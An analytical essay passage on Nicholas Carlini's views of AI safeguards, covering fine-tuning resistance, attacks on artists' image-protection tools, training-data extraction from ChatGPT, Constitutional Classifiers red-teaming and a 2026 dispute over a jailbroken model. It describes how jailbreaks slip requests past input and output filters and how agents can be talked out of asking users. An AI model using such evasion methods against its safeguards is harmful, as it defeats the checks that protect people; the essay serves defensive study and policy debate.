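Six months later, *Deep Ignorance* (2025) provided good evidence for filtering. The researchers removed text related to biological threats from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such text, over ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods, with no visible loss of unrelated abilities. This is consistent with RepNoise and TAR having failed because the knowledge was still in the models. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the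 prompt, for example through a search tool, so the researchers recommend combining filtering with other safeguards.

Carlini's objection therefore still holds, but filtering works better than he seemed to expect. An attacker who already has the right papers can give them to the model, but one who doesn't know what to look for gets much less help from a filtered model than from an ordinary one. Filtering will probably help less as models get better at learning from prompts. It would also be hard to apply to hacking, because finding a flaw to exploit takes much the same knowledge as finding one to fix.

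### Artists' images

A user can fine-tune an image generator on a few of an artist's pictures to produce new ones in the same style, and many artists fear losing customers to such imitations. Several free tools add a protective perturbation, a faint change meant to keep models from learning anything useful from a picture, before the artist posts it. People had downloaded such tools more than a million times. Hönig, Rando and colleagues, again including Carlini, tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024).

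Glaze did worse than its developers had claimed even before anyone tried to defeat it. The researchers had used a standard fine-tuning program that differed slightly from the one in Glaze's own evaluation. Artists cannot control which program an imitator uses, so a tool that depends on that choice offers them little protection.

For the main test, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1, an openly available image generator, on 18 protected pictures by each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary. They tried four ways of getting round the protections, mostly simple processing with off-the-shelf tools. Raters recruited online then compared the imitations with those the same generator made from unprotected pictures. Five people judged each pair, once for quality and once for style. The score is the share of judgements that favoured the imitation from protected pictures, so 50% means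 the protection made no difference and a score near 0% means it worked.

The best single method had a median score above 40% against every tool. It averaged 42.2% for the historical artists and 43.5% for the contemporary ones. Glaze's developers had dismissed an earlier attack partly because it did badly on artists the generator did not already know, but this method did not have that weakness. Without any countermeasure, imitations from Glaze-protected pictures scored 30%, whereas Glaze's own evaluation implied at most 10%.

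Hönig and colleagues call the best imitations indistinguishable, on average, from those based on unprotected art. This slightly overstates the result for any single method, since a score of 40% falls short of the 50% that would mean no difference. When they took the best of the four methods for each picture, the imitations beat the unprotected baseline, but the baseline had only one attempt. The results also varied a lot between artists, and protection looked strongest for those whom the generator imitated badly even from unprotected pictures.

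The raters were not artists, because most artists the team approached were reluctant to join a study that showed the tools' limits. Hönig and colleagues reply that lay people are potential customers. That is a fair answer to the worry about lost sales, though an artist might well notice differences that a customer would miss.

The researchers told the tools' developers about the results before publication. The Glaze team responded with version 2.1, which, unlike version 2.0, protects against the specific attacks in the study. Hönig and colleagues reply that an update does not protect pictures that imitators have already downloaded or that web archives hold, and that the next attacker can adapt to version 2.1. Evani Radiya-Dixit, Carlini and others had made the same argument in 2021 about photographs altered to defeat facial recognition.

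Publishing the study may have harmed the artists it was meant to help. Publishing a flaw in ordinary software usually gets it fixed, but nobody can fix the protection on a picture that is already in circulation. In defence of publishing attacks generally, Carlini told Cognitive Revolution that "the people who know it's easy are not going to write the papers". He favours a minimal demonstration that an attack is easy, and said that spending a year on a special-purpose attack tool might go too far. His defence seems sound here, because the most successful attacks used only techniques older than the protections, and artists who trust a protection that fails may post work they would otherwise have kept offline.

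### What Carlini concludes about law and openness

Carlini mainly asks policymakers to base their decisions on what is technically true. He told Cognitive Revolution that he would be concerned if someone required developers to use a particular defence against fine-tuning that doesn't work, and blamed those who didn't use it. This worry is realistic, because Tamirisa and colleagues presented durable safeguards as a valuable tool for regulators and argued that developers whose models are easy to modify might be legally liable for the resulting harm. Qi and colleagues write that US policymakers had begun to suggest such safeguards to manage the risks of open models.

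A developer can instead assume that attackers will remove the safeguards. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned its open model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking before deciding whether to release it. Even this version performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level. Such a test can still underestimate the risk, since later attackers may have better methods, but it doesn't depend on the safeguards staying in place.

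Carlini also doubts that anyone can remove only the harmful uses of a general tool. He compared it to asking for a hammer that can build all sorts of nice things but that nobody can use for seven dangerous purposes. Similarly, programmers don't have a compiler that produces only harmless software. The hammer analogy is a little too strong, because *Deep Ignorance* suggests that a developer can make a model worse at one dangerous subject while leaving its other abilities mostly intact. The analogy fits hacking better, because the useful and harmful skills overlap almost completely. Carlini mentioned one possible solution, a cryptographic technique called indistinguishability obfuscation, which would in principle let people run a program without being able to look inside it. He said that it is nowhere near practical for models, and that users could still jailbreak the result.

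Even so, Carlini does not oppose open weights. He said that open source had so far been only good for security, and that he would need compelling evidence to change his mind. His main fear is that a few companies or people could end up with abilities that nobody else has, which could happen even if models never become superhuman. He recalled that in the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export. Wide access to encryption helped terrorists communicate in secret, but it also gave everyone online banking and protected dissidents, and he thinks the benefits clearly outweighed the harm. He admitted that the comparison is limited, because encryption can't improve once it is perfect and nobody knows how capable models will become.

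He also said he might change his mind if someone had a "magic box" that could break into any government system in the world, because he would probably not want everyone to have it. But he hesitated even over this, since defenders could use the box to find and repair every flaw.

By April 2026 this was less hypothetical, as Anthropic had restricted access to Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Some commentators feared what would happen once an open-weight model had the same abilities. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* replied that restricting open models for this reason would base one broad policy on many unknowns and might weaken cybersecurity, and that similar alarms over GPT-2 and GPT-4 had faded.

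Restricting access soon created risks of its own. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, Amazon told the White House in June about a jailbreak in Fable, another Anthropic model. The White House then imposed export controls on both models for all foreign nationals, and Anthropic withdrew the models entirely because the rule was too complex to follow. The Stimson Center warns that a government can use such measures as political leverage over companies. Carlini had a similar fear about concentrated power, but he worried mainly about the few who build the models, whereas here a government decided who could use them.

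## What Carlini thinks can work: layers, outside limits and guarantees

In February 2025, Carlini told Cognitive Revolution that his median prediction was that models would stay about as vulnerable as they were then. He still hoped someone would find a way to make them robust, since progress elsewhere in AI had been faster than he expected, but he was not optimistic. In the meantime, he said, people will have to build systems that account for the model making mistakes.

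Organisations already do this with their staff. Carlini's example was a software company where a second programmer must approve every change to the code. The rule works against both honest mistakes and sabotage, and the reviewer doesn't need to know which to expect.

### Limits outside the model

Carlini applied the same idea to AI agents that use a web browser. When OpenAI's Operator, an early example, reached a login page, it asked the user what to do, but an attacker could try to persuade the model not to ask. Carlini suggested putting a check in the program that carries out the model's actions, and said that "nothing that the model says is going to convince that to change." Web pages normally label password boxes in their code, so the program can look for the label, refuse to type there and make the user take over.

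This is an example of system-level design, in which ordinary software or people enforce limits from outside the model. These limits hold even if an attacker completely controls the model, so nobody has to measure how robust the model is.

Carlini acknowledged that such rules make an agent less useful in important ways. An agent that can't enter passwords can't log in unless its user is there to help. A rule also covers only what a programmer can describe exactly. Some websites build their own password box without the standard label, so the program would treat it like any other text field. The rule also doesn't protect an account that is already open, where a hijacked agent could send emails without a password. Carlini also helped develop a broader design that keeps untrusted text away from any model that can act.

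### Patches and guarantees

Carlini also distinguishes between a vulnerability, which is a weakness in a system, and an exploit, which is one way of using it. His example is a flaw that he and several colleagues found in ChatGPT and described in November 2023 in *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*. A simple but odd type of prompt made the chatbot stop behaving like a chatbot and print text it had memorised in training, including a real email address and phone number. For about $200, the team extracted several megabytes of training data. With the most effective version of the attack, over 5% of the output was long passages that matched the training data word for word.

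Ordinary tests had found almost none of this, because the training that made the model a polite assistant also hid what it had memorised. The attack made the model output memorised data about 150 times as often. As far as the team could tell, none of the hundred million people using ChatGPT each week had noticed the problem.

OpenAI could easily block that type of prompt, but the memorised text would still be in the model. The team compared such a patch to a firewall that drops any request containing one known malicious database command. An attacker can get round the firewall by achieving the same result another way. A later conference paper that Carlini co-wrote, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), describes two attacks that undo a model's alignment and recover thousands of training examples, so blocking one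 would have left the other.

Carlini prefers remedies that remove the vulnerability. In his Harvard lecture of September 2025, which Cakar paraphrased, the defence he was most optimistic about was differential privacy. A training method has this property if the resulting model would be almost equally likely whether or not any one example was in the data. In symbols, a randomised training method $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if

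$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

for every two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example and every set $S$ of possible models. When $\varepsilon$ is small, the model reveals very little about any single example. Developers usually achieve this by limiting how far each example can move the parameters and then adding random noise. The guarantee is a proof about the training method, so it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, and it doesn't require anyone to understand how the model works.

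According to Cakar's notes, Carlini said that this kind of training is much slower and makes models less useful, and that companies weren't using it. The guarantee also weakens when information is repeated. If a phone number appears in $k$ examples, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ becomes $e^{k\varepsilon}$, which soon grows too large for the guarantee to mean much. For the same reason, differential privacy can't stop a model from learning how to make a weapon, since that knowledge is spread over many documents.

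A simpler remedy is to leave sensitive data out of the training set. Carlini's example was that no hospital has released a model that leaked its patients' records, because hospitals haven't released models trained on those records. This works better for private records than for dangerous knowledge, because a model can still learn about a dangerous subject from text in the prompt. That isn't a concern with private records, since a user who could paste in a stranger's medical history would already have it.

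### Constitutional Classifiers

These remedies don't help a company that wants its chatbot to teach chemistry but not to help with chemical weapons. No simple rule can identify a dangerous answer the way an outside program can identify a password box, so companies use other models as filters. In the Harvard lecture, Carlini presented one such system, Constitutional Classifiers, as a defence that works fairly well. Anthropic, which employs Carlini, developed the system, and its staff produced most of the published evidence, although Carlini is not an author of either paper discussed here.

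In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues start from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not discuss. It allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. A language model writes many example conversations of both kinds, and software translates some of them or rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. The team then trains two filters on these conversations. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

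Asked why the chatbot can't do this itself, Carlini answered, in Cakar's paraphrase, that it is hard for a model to predict the next word and censor itself at the same time. People, too, often think of a rude reply first and then decide not to say it.

The system mainly targets universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get detailed answers to the vast majority of forbidden questions in a subject. Sharma and colleagues argue these matter most because an amateur making a weapon would need help with many steps and couldn't tell whether any one answer was right.

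#### The first tests

Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by a prototype safeguard, to answer ten forbidden questions using one strategy. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 people together spent more than 3,000 hours trying over two months. None got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype refused too many harmless questions to be sold.

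A more practical version reduced the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. It raised the refusal rate for users' ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed by 23.7%. Some of the prompts were designed to get past classifiers, but nobody adjusted them in response to the results, so the test was closer to a static evaluation than to an adaptive attack.

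Anthropic then put a guarded model online for a week with eight questions about chemical weapons, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. It held for five days. On the last two days, four people got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The participants had some help, since an automatic grader told them how they were doing and Anthropic didn't update the filters during the week. Even so, the public broke the defence within a week, whereas a stricter version had just survived two months of paid attacks.

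#### Later versions

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses in the original design. Attackers could scatter a forbidden request through innocent text to get it past the input filter, or have the model disguise its answer to get it past the output filter, which checked answers without the questions. The new filter checks the question and answer together. Later versions reduced the compute needed by checking everything with a lightweight filter and sending only suspicious conversations to a better one.

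| Version | Red-team queries | Serious breaks | Hours to find a break | Computing cost (original = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair of filters | 695,000 | 13 | 27 | 100 |
| One filter for question and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 100 | 150 |
| Cheap filter, then a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 33 | 28 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 30 | 3.5 |

A break counted as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight test questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The hours aren't fully comparable, because the first two figures cover only universal jailbreaks and the other two cover all serious breaks.

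The final version clearly costs less to run, and it refused only 0.05% of real queries. It is much less certain that the last step improved security. If the final version had been no better than the one before it, testers would have been expected to find about 1.7 serious breaks in 198,000 queries, with a 48% chance of finding one or none. Even at the original system's rate, that chance would have been about 12%. Both percentages assume that the queries were independent, which is not quite true. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the third version either, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

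The jailbreaks also made the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 got 74% on a set of hard science questions when asked normally, but 32% and 49% when two of the jailbreaks disguised the questions and answers. A jailbreak that lowers accuracy this much is much less useful to someone trying to make a weapon. But Cunningham and colleagues warn that attackers can probably find versions that reduce accuracy less.

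#### A patch worth having

When a student asked whether it was sustainable to fix machine learning with more machine learning, Carlini answered, in Cakar's paraphrase, that the classifiers are very much a patch but the world essentially runs on patches. He would like a defence that works universally but doesn't know how to build one. He compared the trade-off to choosing a front door. A bank vault door would be safer, but most people settle for wood and a single deadbolt.

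He had already told Cognitive Revolution why patching might eventually lead to something stronger. Some encryption rests on a stated assumption, such as the difficulty of factoring large numbers. But AES, the standard cipher for protecting files and web traffic, has no general proof of security. It came from decades of cryptographers breaking ciphers and fixing the weaknesses. Carlini said the same could happen in machine learning, but that it would probably be harder because a model has to be useful first and secure second. He would prefer a defence that people can explain, but would rather have an unexplained one than none.

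The classifiers seem well suited to defending against universal jailbreaks. These jailbreaks are dangerous partly because anyone can copy them, so making them rare and blocking each one once it becomes known helps a lot. The classifiers would protect a single valuable secret poorly, since a narrow jailbreak that works once would be enough to reveal it.

### Layers that fail together

Anthropic presents the classifiers as one part of defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection so that one failure doesn't defeat the whole. The benefit depends on whether the layers fail on the same attacks. For two layers,

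$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{first fails}) \times P(\text{second fails} \mid \text{first fails}).$$

If two layers each miss 10% of attacks independently, 1% get through both, but if they miss the same attacks, the second layer adds nothing and 10% still get through.

In the final version of the classifiers, the low-compute filter is a probe, a small classifier that reads the main model's internal activity instead of its text. It needs almost no extra compute because the main model has already done most of the computation. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less with a separate filter's scores than those of two separate filters agreed with each other, so combining the probe with a separate filter caught more. But Adam Gleave, who questioned Carlini after the 2024 talk, thinks probes weaken defence in depth because they make several defences depend on the same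 internal activity, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. Both could be right, because Cunningham and colleagues measured agreement on recorded jailbreaks, while someone deliberately attacking the probe might find inputs that defeat several layers at once.

Gleave also considers account bans a weak layer for now, because banned users can cheaply buy new accounts from resellers. He suggests a minimum deposit, which would make each new account more expensive without requiring users to identify themselves.

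### What a jailbreak costs now

Some of the best outside evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for several leading companies. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, a researcher there, roughly measured a model's safeguards by how long his team took to break them. The team broke one model in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public, but needed over seven hours to break another released six months later. The talk is undated, but Davies mentioned recent work on GPT-5, which places it in late 2025 or soon after.

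The time varied just as much within a single model. Davies's team needed about 5 hours to jailbreak one model on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful topics. More capable models were only slightly harder to break, so Davies attributed the improvement mainly to companies' deliberate investment, for example in separate classifiers. His team had still broken every model it tested, and he thought the field was a long way from solving the problem.

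Later figures from Anthropic's own tests are higher. Cunningham and colleagues report 27 to 100 hours, and by June 2026 the company said that thousands of hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak for its newest public model. These figures are hard to compare with Davies's because the testers, questions and definitions of success all differed.

The evidence probably counts against a strong version of Carlini's thesis, that safeguards make no real difference to a skilled attacker, but it doesn't refute his actual view. By the standard that he and Nasr's team took from cryptography, a defence that one skilled team can break in a working day isn't secure. Attacks have become harder, but only on the few subjects where companies have spent heavily.

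The effort an attack takes matters more for a hosted model than it did for the image defences of 2018, because the company can watch for accounts that keep triggering its filters and retrain the filters after a break. The attacker may then have to start over. This depends on the company noticing the break, and a careful attacker will keep a jailbreak secret.

### Mythos and Fable in 2026

Carlini's job at Anthropic includes testing whether hackers could misuse its models. In February 2026 he tried a new model, Claude Mythos, and was staggered by what it could do, according to OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild*. He later said that Mythos had helped him find more bugs in a couple of weeks than he used to find without it, according to 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026).

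In April, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners under Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software first. Willison thought the restriction sounded necessary. Limiting access is a safeguard outside the model, so a clever prompt can't bypass it, but it can fail in other ways. Tom's Hardware reported in *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* that unauthorised people reached the model that same month using information from a data breach.

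On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a successor. Mythos 5 went to trusted partners, and Fable 5, the same model with much stronger safeguards, went to the public. When a classifier flags a request to Fable about hacking, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that an attacker who got slightly past them would still be some way from anything dangerous.

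#### The dispute over Fable

Three days later, export controls took both models offline, after Amazon researchers had got round Fable's safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said it essentially consisted of asking the model to fix flaws in a particular codebase. The company said that perfect resistance is probably impossible for any developer at present. It aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, and to catch the rest by monitoring.

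Anthropic's later tests supported its claim that the jailbreak gave attackers little help. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws. Fable had shown how to exploit one of those flaws, and Anthropic said that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do so too. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report on the jailbreak and said Anthropic wasn't paying her, told *The Atlantic* that this was "the model working as intended" for defenders (quoted in Willison, 2026).

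Others saw a failure. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) that people had got past the restriction within days of the launch. An administration official quoted in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) said that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. A source familiar with the administration's thinking added that the company had at first dismissed the problem, but a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix it.

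Much of this disagreement was about the threat model. Anthropic had promised to prevent broad access to Mythos's hacking abilities, and by that standard the safeguards held. The government apparently treated any bypass as a failure. Anthropic said that standard would stop nearly all new releases if applied to everyone, and Carlini's research suggests that no current model would meet it. The evidence about harm favours Anthropic, though much of it comes from the company itself.

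Officials told Axios that Carlini, Logan Graham and Dave Orr would meet the Commerce Department on 15 June. Graham leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, and Orr is the company's head of safeguards. Axios didn't report what Carlini intended to argue, so Anthropic's public position may not be his.

#### How it ended

The controls ended on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had already restored Mythos 5 for some US organisations after the government approved this on 26 June. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted ordinary programming work more often. A US official told Axios that two government agencies had rejected an earlier set of changes as inadequate (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). One was the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.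 According to Anthropic, the center's researchers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

In Carlini's terms, the new classifier patches an exploit. Anthropic more or less accepts this, since it expects people to keep finding jailbreaks and has started a programme for outside researchers to report them. It is also drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating the severity of jailbreaks. The criteria would be how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. The companies drafting the scale also sell the models it would be used on, so the scores will be more convincing if outsiders assign them.
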